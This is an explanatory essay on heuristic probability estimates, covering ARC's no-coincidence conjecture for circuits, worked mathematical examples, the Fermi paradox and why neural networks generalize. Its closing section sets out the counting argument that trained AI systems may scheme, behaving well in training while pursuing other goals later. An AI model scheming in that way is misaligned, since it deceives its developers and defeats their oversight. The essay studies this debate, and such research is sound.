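Requiring a probability above zero is a stronger demand than it may seem. Suppose each whole number seems to have some property with probability 99.9%. The chance that the first 10,000 numbers all have it is then about 0.005%, and the chance that every number has it is zero. If every number does have it, a sound estimator must accept some argument that the probability gets close to 1 very quickly as the numbers grow, and that argument is the reason the claim is true.

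An estimator can also be sound for uninteresting reasons. It might never give a probability of zero without a disproof, or always favour the side that argues longest. It might give a claim a 50% chance because it has held for the first 10¹⁰⁰ numbers, which is evidence that the claim is true but doesn't explain why. Or it might always reserve a little probability for reasons that nobody has found yet, much as a cautious forecaster moves an estimate towards the middle. Christiano and colleagues want to know whether such caution is justified by a concrete reason that exists whenever a confident estimate fails.

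Christiano and colleagues don't expect a proof, since it would have to rule out grand coincidences, and nobody knows how to do that even for a single statement. Their evidence is mathematicians' experience. Mathematicians believe many conjectures they can't prove, but Christiano and colleagues think that heuristic arguments adequately explain a significant majority of the well-studied patterns. They would expect a thorough investigation of an unexplained pattern to find an explanation within months or perhaps years.

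The claim that surprising failures have reasons is an informed impression, because its proponents did not count explained and unexplained patterns. It also relies on mathematicians' sense of when something has been explained, as nobody has a formal definition. Its proponents argue that forgotten failures are unlikely to distort this impression, because an inexplicable pattern would be famous. But Chebyshev's bias shows that a reason can go unrecognised for decades.

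Their best candidate for an exception is the consistency of ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics. Infinitely many proofs are possible, and if each had some independent chance of producing a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. Most mathematicians believe none does. One possible reason is that the axioms describe sets built in stages from simpler ones, but Christiano and colleagues think it is too early to say whether this counts as a heuristic argument.

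### A conjecture about circuits

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a precise version for circuits, which use simple gates to turn one string of 0s and 1s into another. ARC's version is about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs. For such a circuit C, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

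A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. Treating them as independent, the chance that none does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

because 1 − y is close to e^(−y) when y is small, and 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ. With n = 3 there are 64 such inputs, each with a chance of 1/8, and (7/8)⁶⁴ is about 1 in 5,000. The approximation e⁻⁸ gives 1 in 3,000. With n = 10 the chance is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

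Some circuits nevertheless have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an ending of n zeros into an ending of n ones. Luck can't explain such cases once n is large. ARC's example of a random circuit has n² layers of n gates, each chosen from 40,320 possible gates. For n = 20, there are at most about 2^231,000 such circuits, while a random shuffle has the property with probability about 2^(−1,500,000). If the circuits all behaved like random shuffles, we wouldn't expect even one to have the property.

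ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and that a short message can point this structure out. Formally, there is an algorithm V, called the verifier, which receives a circuit C and a string s, called the advice, and runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input). It meets two conditions:

- For every C such that P(C) is true, there is an s of polynomial length in the size of C for which V(C, s) = 1.
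- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such s exists.

The advice serves as a heuristic argument, and the verifier checks whether it is good enough. Without the 99% condition, a verifier could accept everything. The remaining 1% allows for arguments that make the property plausible without guaranteeing it. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Among the inputs ending in n zeros, the scrambled part then takes only 2ⁿ values, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing the forbidden ending. The chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier has to accept circuits like this even when they lack the property, because it may be unable to tell them from those that have it.

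If the conjecture required that the verifier never wrongly accept a circuit, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a short certificate can confirm a yes, and coNP is the class for which one can confirm a no. A single bad input proves that a circuit lacks the property, but proving that it has the property seems to require ruling out all 2²ⁿ inputs. Whether a circuit has the property is one of the hardest questions in coNP, so short certificates for it would give short certificates for everything in coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that such certificates exist, but ARC's weaker conjecture can be true even if they don't.

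ARC took several attempts to word the conjecture. It first considered circuits that always output 1, but many random circuits do so anyway, and a verifier could test a few random inputs without any advice. ARC thinks a similar trick may still make the current version true for an uninteresting reason.

### Follow-up work

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of December 2026. A refutation is likely to be hard because the conjecture is true if NP equals coNP. Refuting it would therefore show that they differ, which would also settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem. ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the usual axioms, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

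Under an extra assumption, one can raise the 99% arbitrarily close to 100% for circuits that lack the property. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of these circuits. Standard methods can translate any circuit C into a circuit C′ that lacks the property exactly when the verifier wrongly accepts C. A new verifier then accepts C only if the old one accepts both C and C′. Circuits with the property still pass, but a wrongly accepted circuit now passes only if the old verifier also wrongly accepts C′. If that happens half the time in each round, repeating the construction for seven rounds reduces the error from 1% to about 0.008%.

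The extra assumption is that the translation doesn't always turn one mistake into another, which is plausible but unproved. The advice and running time may also grow very quickly with each round, so the procedure doesn't lead to a practical verifier that makes no mistakes.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a version of the conjecture closer to real AI systems. They needed networks with random weights that behave like random functions, giving nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they found that the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, must be nonlinear and average zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets it only after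 one subtracts its average, 1/√(2π).

The conjecture concerns tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. It treats as rare the property that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every place. About 37% of random networks have this property, because each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the expected number of such inputs is one. A verifier that accepts all of these networks therefore can't meet the conjecture's requirement of rejecting 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the outputs would repair the statement, since the chance of a random network having the property would then be about e^(−2^(n/2)).

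Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They say a proof of ARC's version would be evidence that rare behaviour comes with detectable structure, which would make AI systems easier to interpret. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect some inside AI models. The answer matters to ARC because it wants to explain how trained networks come to perform so much better than random ones. In a note on a cross-posted copy, *A computational no coincidence principle*, ARC says its research agenda rests partly on the conjecture, but that it hasn't worked on the conjecture directly for a while.

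### Truths without short reasons

Some surprising statements may be true without any reason short enough for anyone to find. According to *Opinion 90*, an essay on a Rutgers University mathematics site, most mathematicians take it on faith that coincidences have reasons, and can't prove it. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) uses Gowers's account of his work to argue that mathematicians' usual picture of what they do looks unreasonable in light of complexity theory's theorems about how hard it can be to deduce or prove things.

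When the website Edge asked for a true statement without a proof, the physicist and mathematician Freeman Dyson suggested that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. For example, reversing 131072 gives 270131, which is not a power of five. The digits of large powers of two look random, and powers of five are so rare that the chance of a match falls about tenfold with each extra digit. If there are no exceptions among numbers of up to 100 digits, the expected number of exceptions among longer numbers is roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if the digits have no relevant pattern, there is nothing to base a proof on.

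Christiano and colleagues can accept this example, because they expect unprovable truths to be common. Dyson's statement has no known proof, but the argument just given is a good heuristic argument for it. Only an exception to the statement would be a coincidence that needed a further reason. They think mathematicians prove so many theorems partly because they choose subjects with plenty of structure, such as the primes. That choice may also make reasons look more common than they are.

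A result with a very long proof may still have a shorter reason. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts Alpöge's proof at about 17 million lines of computer code. Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) reports that a team of mathematicians compressed it to some 76,000 lines. Mathematicians also had a heuristic reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis well before anyone proved it, since it follows from the idea that the primes behave much like random numbers.

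A surprising truth is harder to account for when the only explanation is a check of every possibility. This check is always possible for a circuit with finitely many inputs, but it doesn't explain why every case came out the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore count a long argument as a poor explanation. ARC conjectures that its circuits always have a better one, but this is a bet and doesn't answer the objection. Even if ARC is right, the explanation could run to millions of steps. ARC accepts this because it wants explanations that a computer can use, even if people can't understand them.

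### From mathematics to forecasts

The principle extends most easily to physical systems with known rules. In the example of the 15 pool balls, an estimate that presumes independence leaves out the possibility that all the balls start out moving almost parallel to the dividing line and so can stay on the left for a long time. Christiano and colleagues calculate that this possibility eventually accounts for most of the remaining bias towards the left. They add that estimates of this kind would fail completely for a physical system in which complex life evolved. In both cases, someone who knew the rules could in principle have found the reason for the failure.

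Forecasts about society differ because the forecaster doesn't know all the relevant facts. For example, AI Digest's survey gave people too low a starting figure for AI companies' revenue. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from the correct starting figure gives $21.8 billion, so bad data could account for about $6 billion of the $14 billion miss. Forecasters couldn't have corrected that part of the error by thinking harder about the survey's figures.

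A forecast can also fail by luck. When millions of people buy lottery tickets, someone may win against odds of millions to one, for no reason that a forecaster could have used. Every event has causes, even a coin landing heads, so after a forecast fails, someone can nearly always tell a story about why. The story explains the failure only if it makes the result less surprising.

How strongly a miss points to a flaw depends on how unlikely the forecast made the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a forecast rests on a serious mistake in its reasoning or data, and that the event would then have a 30% chance. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a mistake once the event has happened:

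| Chance of the event if the forecast is sound | Probability of a mistake, given the event |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

In mathematics, a surprising result can be so improbable that luck is practically ruled out, but forecasts rarely give such low probabilities. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. On the same assumptions, the fact that it did implies a 59% chance that their forecast involved a serious mistake. That figure is too high if one picks this result out of 38 because it was surprising. Nobody can rerun the years from 2022 to 2025 to see how often AI would have reached that standard in time.

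## Finding the missing reason in failed estimates

Expecting a failed estimate to have a reason is of little use without a way to find that reason. In mathematics, people can write down the estimate, the true answer and the correction, so anyone can follow the whole search. Christiano and colleagues work through several examples, starting with a circuit small enough to check by hand.

### Two gates with a shared input

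A logic circuit combines 0s and 1s. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The simplest way to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs is to go through the gates in order and treat the two inputs of each gate as independent. If the inputs are 1 with probabilities p and q, an AND gate outputs 1 with probability pq, an OR gate with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), and an XOR gate with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

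The example has three inputs and ends in an XOR of two AND gates. The method gives each AND gate a 3/8 probability of outputting 1, so the estimate for the output is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or 30/64. But only two of the eight possible inputs, 100 and 001, produce a 1, so the true probability is 16/64.

The following wiring of inputs x, y and z gives these numbers. One AND gate takes XOR(x, z) and OR(x, y), and the other takes XOR(x, z) and OR(y, z). Each AND gate does output 1 for three of the eight inputs, so the error must come from the final step. Because the AND gates share the input XOR(x, z), they tend to agree, and the final gate outputs 1 only when they differ.

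Half the time the shared gate is 0, so both AND gates and the output are 0. The other half, each AND gate passes on the value of its OR gate, which is 1 with probability 3/4. If the OR gates were independent, they would differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8, and the new estimate would be 1/2 × 3/8, or 12/64.

That estimate is closer than 30/64, but it is now too low because the OR gates are also related. When the shared gate is 1, exactly one of x and z is 1. One OR gate is then 1 and the other equals y, so they differ half the time. The estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 16/64, which is correct.

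### Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s, but a heuristic argument can make most of the theorem plausible in a few lines.

Let a be at least as large as b. Then aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range of aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b, and about (2^(1/n) − 1)a of them are nth powers. If the two properties are unrelated, the expected number of solutions for this a is

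a × (2^(1/n) − 1)a / aⁿ = (2^(1/n) − 1)/aⁿ⁻².

Summing this over every a, and rounding down the number of nth powers in each range, gives a 2.8% chance of any solution for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all larger n combined. For n = 3 the terms shrink only as fast as 1/a, so their sum grows without limit and the estimated probability of a solution is 1.

Christiano and colleagues then look for relations that the estimate for n = 4 leaves out:

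| Consideration | Effect | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | − 0.5 points | 2.3% |
| Solutions with a common factor reduce to smaller ones | × 0.61 | 1.4% |
| Sums and fourth powers are both more common low in the range | × 1.18 | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | × 4/3 | 2.2% |

When a = 6, the only fourth power between 1,296 and 2,592 is 7⁴ = 2,401, so b⁴ would have to be 1,105, which is not a fourth power because it lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296. The next correction counts only pairs a and b with no common factor, because if both were multiples of some k > 1, dividing the whole solution by k would give a smaller one that the search has already ruled out. Two random whole numbers have no common factor with probability 6/π², or about 0.61.

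The last correction comes from remainders after division by 5. The remainder of n⁴ is 0 if n is a multiple of 5, and 1 otherwise. If a, b and c have no common factor, the equation can therefore hold only when exactly one of a and b is a multiple of 5 and c is not. The chance of this is 2 × 1/5 × 4/5 × 4/5 = 32/125. If the remainders were unrelated, the chance of a match would be 24/125. The factor of 4/3 is the ratio of these two chances.

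Other divisors raise or lower the estimate with no consistent pattern. None of these relations changes the conclusion, and checking a modest number of further cases reduces the chance of a solution to about 0.01%.

For n = 3, the first guess predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million, but there are none. If solutions turned up independently, the chance of finding none when three are expected would be e⁻³, or 5%. Leaving out solutions with a common factor lowers the expected number to about 1.8 and raises the chance of finding none to 16%, so a person could reasonably have attributed the failure to luck.

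The real reason is that solutions generate one another. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³.

Any solution therefore leads to another whose numbers have roughly nine times as many digits, and so on forever. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since no small solution exists, no large one can either, and the probability falls from 1 to 0. Mathematicians noticed this centuries before anyone proved the full theorem, but it is much harder to see than the fact that one of two neighbouring numbers is even.

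The similar equation a³ + b³ = 9c³ does have solutions. One is 1³ + 2³ = 9 × 1³, which leads to infinitely many others in which a, b and c have no common factor. An estimate that treats solutions as independent misses this all-or-nothing pattern.

### When nothing was missing

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers can never add up to another fourth power. But a heuristic argument gives an expected number of solutions that grows without limit. There are about N³ ways to choose three numbers up to N, and the probability that their fourth powers add up to a fourth power is around 1/N³, so each doubling of N adds the same small amount to the expected number of solutions.

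On the same assumptions, a fuller calculation gives about 0.1 × ln N solutions up to N, not counting reorderings. That is only about one solution up to 100,000, and a search that far would have roughly a 30% chance of finding nothing. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest counterexample:

95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

Someone who remembered the cubes might have wrongly taken the lack of small solutions as a sign of hidden structure. In both cases the failed search was only mildly surprising. For cubes, the evidence of a real obstacle was the formula connecting their solutions. Christiano and colleagues think such cases are unusual. When the simple argument predicts a few solutions to an equation, it is usually right.

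### Round trips through a network

The third example shows how combining two good arguments can make an estimate worse. It uses a set of towns joined by one-way roads, where each road has a number called its weight. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every town exactly once, and its weight is the product of the weights of its roads. The problem is to find the total weight of all the Hamiltonian cycles. With 20 towns and a road in each direction between every pair, there are 19! cycles, or about 120 million billion, which is too many to add up one by one.

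An example with three towns shows what goes wrong. Suppose the road from A to B has weight 100 and the other five roads each have weight 1. The trip A–B–C–A has weight 100 and the reverse trip has weight 1, so the true total is 101.

| Method | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Average weight of all roads | 10,719 |
| Average weight of the roads out of each town | 101 |
| Average weight of the roads into each town | 101 |
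| Roads out and roads in, treated as independent | 0.95 |
| The same, allowing for repeated roads | 182 |

With n towns there are (n − 1)! round trips. The simplest estimate, S₀, multiplies this number by Wⁿ, where W is the average weight of a road. Here n is 3 and W is 17.5, so S₀ is 2 × 17.5³, or about 10,719. This is much too high because it allows a trip to use the heavy road several times. A real trip leaves each town exactly once, so a better estimate multiplies the average weights of the roads out of each town, which are 50.5, 1 and 1. Doubling the product gives 101. The same calculation with the roads into each town also gives 101.

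Both are exact here, but in larger networks they can differ widely, even in sign. Each contains information the other lacks. When all weights are positive, Christiano and colleagues combine them by presuming independence again, which gives S_out × S_in / S₀. For many kinds of network, this combined estimate is better than either alone. But when a few roads carry most of the weight, it can be much worse, even worse than S₀. In the example it gives 0.95, over 100 times too low.

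If three roads are drawn at random, each with a chance proportional to its weight, the heavy road has a 95% chance of coming up on each draw. So it will usually appear at least twice, and then the roads neither leave each town once nor enter each town once. The combined estimate treats these two conditions as independent, so it counts this one obstacle twice.

The correction divides the estimate by the probability that no road appears twice. (Christiano and colleagues write that one should multiply, but their derivation leads to division.) Here that probability is 0.52%, so the estimate rises from 0.95 to 182, which is less than twice the true total. The exact probability is hard to calculate for a large network, so they estimate it by treating repeats of different roads as independent. In their tests, the corrected estimate was typically much better than estimates based on only the roads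 out or only the roads in.

### A procedure for repairing estimates

The general procedure these examples suggest is to list everything the estimate treats as unrelated, find where the error is concentrated, look for a relation there, and recalculate with that relation included and everything else still treated as independent.

Listing the assumptions takes some care because they are often implicit. *Heuristics in Arithmetic and randomness* (2023), a set of lecture slides, calls the habit of treating everything else as random "more hubristic than heuristic". For Fermat's equation, the list has to include the two properties of each number and the assumption that a solution for one value of a is unrelated to solutions for other values.

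The error is easiest to find when one can check the parts of the estimate separately. In the circuit, both AND gates had the right probability, so the error had to be in the final gate. In the network problem, the estimate did badly for networks with a few very heavy roads, which suggested that the error came from repeated roads. For Fermat's equation with n = 3, the only sign of an error was that there were fewer solutions than estimated, and somebody had to discover an algebraic identity to explain why.

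*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that a good heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This gives a test of whether to keep looking for a missing reason. If a person can tell in advance that an estimate will be too low for networks with one dominant road, the estimate leaves out something they already know. Once nobody can recognise a pattern in the errors, further searching is less likely to help.

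Choosing the relation is the step most open to abuse. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone who is allowed to prove any property of the primes, and then treat the primes as a random set with that property, can reach whatever conclusion they like.

Sometimes the search for a reason finds nothing, but counting can still correct the estimate. If twin primes stopped appearing after some point, nobody should keep betting on them at the old odds until someone explains why. Counting works differently from finding a reason, though. If one round trip weighs 1 more than expected, that alone raises the total by 1. If 1,000 randomly chosen trips all weigh 7, it is sensible to guess that the millions of others weigh about 7 too, although nobody yet knows why.

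### Why the sky looks empty

The same procedure can help outside mathematics. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, if the galaxy has so many stars, we see no sign of other civilisations. People often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by factors such as the share of habitable planets where life begins, the share of those where it becomes intelligent, and how long civilisations send out signals. Many published guesses for these factors imply that the galaxy has many detectable civilisations.

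*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) explains the conflict with a simplified example. Suppose there are 100 billion stars and nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. Each star then has a one in a billion chance of a civilisation, and the expected number of civilisations is 100. If the stars are independent, the chance of an empty galaxy is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the expected number is still 100, but 21.45% of the galaxies in a simulation were empty.

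The estimate left out a relation between the stars. If life rarely begins on one suitable planet, it rarely begins on others either, so the unknown factors affect every star at once, like the shared gate in the circuit. The median galaxy in this version has about nine civilisations, and a minority of very crowded galaxies raises the average to 100. The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* later borrowed this method of drawing each factor at random.

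For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first picked published guesses for each factor at random. This gave a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. With their own ranges for the factors, the chances were 52% and 38%, even though the average number of civilisations in the galaxy was about 27 million. When they took into account that we see no other civilisations, the chances rose to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. According to *SSC Journal Club* (2018), which declared the paradox solved, multiplying the best guesses instead gives less than one chance in a million billion billion billion that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

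Critics think this is premature. Most of the effect comes from one factor, the chance that life begins on a habitable planet, which Sandberg and colleagues allow to vary over an enormous range. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic value, the uncertainty about this one gives a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. When one critic rebuilt the model with a range for this factor taken from published guesses, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell from 26% to 0.004%, while the chance for the galaxy stayed at about 50%. With the critic's preferred values, the chance for the galaxy fell to 6%.

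A defender can reply that a very wide range is honest because nobody knows how life began, and that an event with a 6% chance is hardly a paradox. The critic's better point is about how people set such ranges. A share can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so widening its range mostly adds low values. If people widen the range whenever someone proposes a new way life might begin, an empty galaxy will look more likely, even though another route to life should make it less likely.

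Life appeared soon after the Earth formed, but this may be only weak evidence that life begins easily. Suppose life took 0.5 billion of the Earth's 4.5 billion years to begin. Among planets where life has begun by now, a start at that time is at most about 3.3 times as likely if life begins easily as if it hardly ever begins. Even this evidence disappears if intelligence takes another 3.5 billion years to evolve. Anyone able to ask by now how easily life begins would then live on a planet where it began within the first billion years, and a start halfway through that period is not evidence that life begins easily. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers have used different formulas for this evidence. Its own formula also includes the chance that anybody exists at all, which is higher if life begins easily.

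Sandberg and colleagues explain why an empty sky need not surprise us, but they don't identify which factor is small, and the answer matters for humanity's prospects. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that some very unlikely step, the Great Filter, stops life from spreading through the galaxy. If we have already passed that step, as we would have if it were the origin of life, the silence is no threat to us, but if it lies ahead, our chances are poor. By this logic, finding ancient life on Mars would be bad news, because it would make several early steps look easy. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the idea behind the filter, that our evolution required a series of extremely improbable steps.

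*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) explains the silence through time and distance. Its model includes how long each stage of life lasts, how often life dies out and how far away we could detect it. If Earth's timeline is typical, the model predicts no contact. This explanation and the one from shared uncertainty can both be true. Each makes the silence unsurprising, so the silence alone is weak evidence for choosing between them.

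## A failed counting argument and the debate about scheming

A counting argument is an argument that an outcome is likely because most possibilities are of that kind. Most lottery tickets lose, so any given ticket will probably lose. Some AI researchers use this reasoning to argue that advanced systems will scheme, which means behaving well in training to pursue other goals later. Critics answer that the same reasoning implies that large neural networks can't learn anything beyond their training examples, which is false.

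### Seven binary inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples, usually by a method called gradient descent. The network generalizes if it also gives correct answers for inputs that weren't among the examples.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies a case small enough to count the possible functions. The network's input is a string of seven digits, each 0 or 1, and its answer is 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and a function gives an answer for each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If the training examples fix the answers for 64 of the inputs, the other 64 answers can be anything, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions, or about 18 billion billion, that fit the examples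 perfectly.

Only one of these functions gets all the remaining inputs right. About 97% of them get between 24 and 40 of the 64 right, much as coin tosses would, and only one in 220 billion gets 58 or more. If training picked a fitting function at random, the network would do no better than chance on new inputs. Mingard and colleagues tested a learner that does pick at random, and it did no better than chance. Their neural networks did far better when the function they had to learn was fairly simple.

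The count relies on the presumption of independence, because it treats the network's answer to a new input as unrelated to the answers the network has already learned. Networks do generalize, so their answers to new inputs must be related in some way to the learned ones.

### Fitting random labels

Statisticians had an explanation for models that can express only a limited set of functions. If there are |H| functions in the set, and one of them fits m randomly chosen examples perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new inputs is at most

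(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m.

With 64 training examples and 95% confidence, a model limited to a million functions makes errors on at most 26% of new inputs. For a network that can express all 2¹²⁸ functions, the limit is 143%, which guarantees nothing. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the lack of a guarantee never implied that such networks must fail, although many statisticians expected them to.

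In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether large networks can in practice reach only a small set of sensible functions. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced the correct label of every training image with a random one. This left no pattern to learn, so a network limited to sensible functions should have been unable to fit the labels.

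| Network | Parameters | Random labels fitted | New images right after random labels | New images right after true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images, which is 10% with ten classes. Training took only slightly longer than with true labels. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, a network reproduced 95.2% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

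The networks and the training method were the same in both cases, so any explanation of the good results has to involve the data as well. Standard techniques for discouraging memorization can't explain the results in the table, because Zhang and colleagues had switched them off. Switching them on raised the best network's accuracy only from 85.8% to about 89%.

### A bias towards simple functions

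Many parameter settings produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this for a network with seven binary inputs. They chose the parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and recorded which function the network computed each time.

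Some functions turned up repeatedly. If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and we would not expect any to turn up twice. The results fit a simple formula in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1.1% for the most common one. The formula is an extrapolation for the vast majority of functions, which were too rare to appear in any sample.

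All the common functions were simple, in the sense that a computer could compress the list of their 128 answers into a short description. This agrees with a general result about maps from inputs to outputs, which limits the probability of a function f to roughly

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of its description in bits and a and b are constants.

The bias toward simple functions has to be strong because there are so many complex ones. About 2ᴷ functions have a description of K bits. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has the same total weight.

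Suppose the correct function takes 20 bits to describe, so its weight is 2⁻²⁰. The functions that take 100 bits have a total weight of 1, but only about one in 2⁶⁴ of them matches 64 training examples by luck, so those that match have a total weight of about 2⁻⁶⁴. The correct function outweighs them by 2⁴⁴ to 1, or about 18 trillion to 1. If every function had the same weight, the 2³⁶ complex functions that fit the examples would together outweigh the correct one by about 69 billion to 1.

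### Testing the explanation

A bias towards simple functions could exist without being the reason that networks generalize, so Mingard and colleagues varied its strength. In networks whose units apply the function tanh, spreading the random starting values of the parameters more widely weakens the bias by making complex functions more common. Networks with a narrow spread and networks with a spread eight times as wide both learned the 64 examples perfectly. The networks with the wider spread did much worse on new inputs when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

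Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but that wasn't enough to make up for the number of complex functions. A preference for simplicity therefore explains why networks generalize only if it is strong enough to outweigh that number.

There is less evidence for realistic networks. An earlier version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports the same pattern for networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. A wider spread of starting values made complex functions more common and increased the errors on new images. But these networks were too large for the researchers to repeat the full calculation.

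Valle Pérez and colleagues also used the bias to calculate upper limits on the error rate of networks trained on 10,000 images to sort images into two groups. For handwritten digits, the limit was 13.4% and the actual error rate was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 48.5%, barely below the 50% expected from guessing at random, and the actual rate was 32.0%. The limits also assume that gradient descent is roughly equally likely to reach any parameter setting that fits the examples. The researchers found that two variants of gradient descent roughly fit this assumption, but only on the network with seven inputs.

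The bias toward simple functions also depends on the network's design, so not every neural network has it. In very wide random networks, ReLU activations make the outputs for different inputs more alike with each layer, while tanh activations can produce the random-looking functions that Dunbar and Aaronson needed for their conjecture.

### What simplicity leaves unexplained

Sterkenburg and colleagues see a gap in all explanations of this kind. The classical theorem is about the size of a set of functions, and they know of no comparable theorem that a single function will predict well because it is simple. Whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. For example, the functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet for suitably chosen points, however many, every pattern of yes-or-no labels has a value of α that fits it.

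The explanation therefore also needs the premise that real data are simple in the same way as the functions that networks favour. This is plausible, and the random labels show what happens when it is false. But nobody can establish the premise by pointing to the success of neural networks, since that success is what it is supposed to explain. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that some of the simplicity may come from how people collect and organise data, and that the premise may hold for some tasks and not for others.

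Mingard and colleagues say that their methods are unlikely to explain how networks learn useful features, or why changes in design and tuning improve them further. They also think that much of the progress in large language models comes from biases other than simplicity. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about the future but call present understanding "primitive". The bias towards simple functions explains well why the equal-weight count fails, but researchers can't yet use it to predict what a particular large model will do in a situation unlike its training, which is the question in the debate about scheming.

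### The counting argument for scheming

Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument in his report *Scheming AIs*, and Evan Hubinger has defended a version of it. A system that does well in training because it shares its makers' aims must have fairly specific goals, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training helps it pursue that goal later. One reader illustrated this with a dictionary, where a list of systems that care about aardvarks, abacuses and so on is much longer than a list of systems that care about being helpful. There are more possible schemers, so we should expect training to produce one unless something favours the alternatives.

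Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and finds a "hazy" version more convincing. In the hazy version, a system could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody gives a reason to think training would avoid it.

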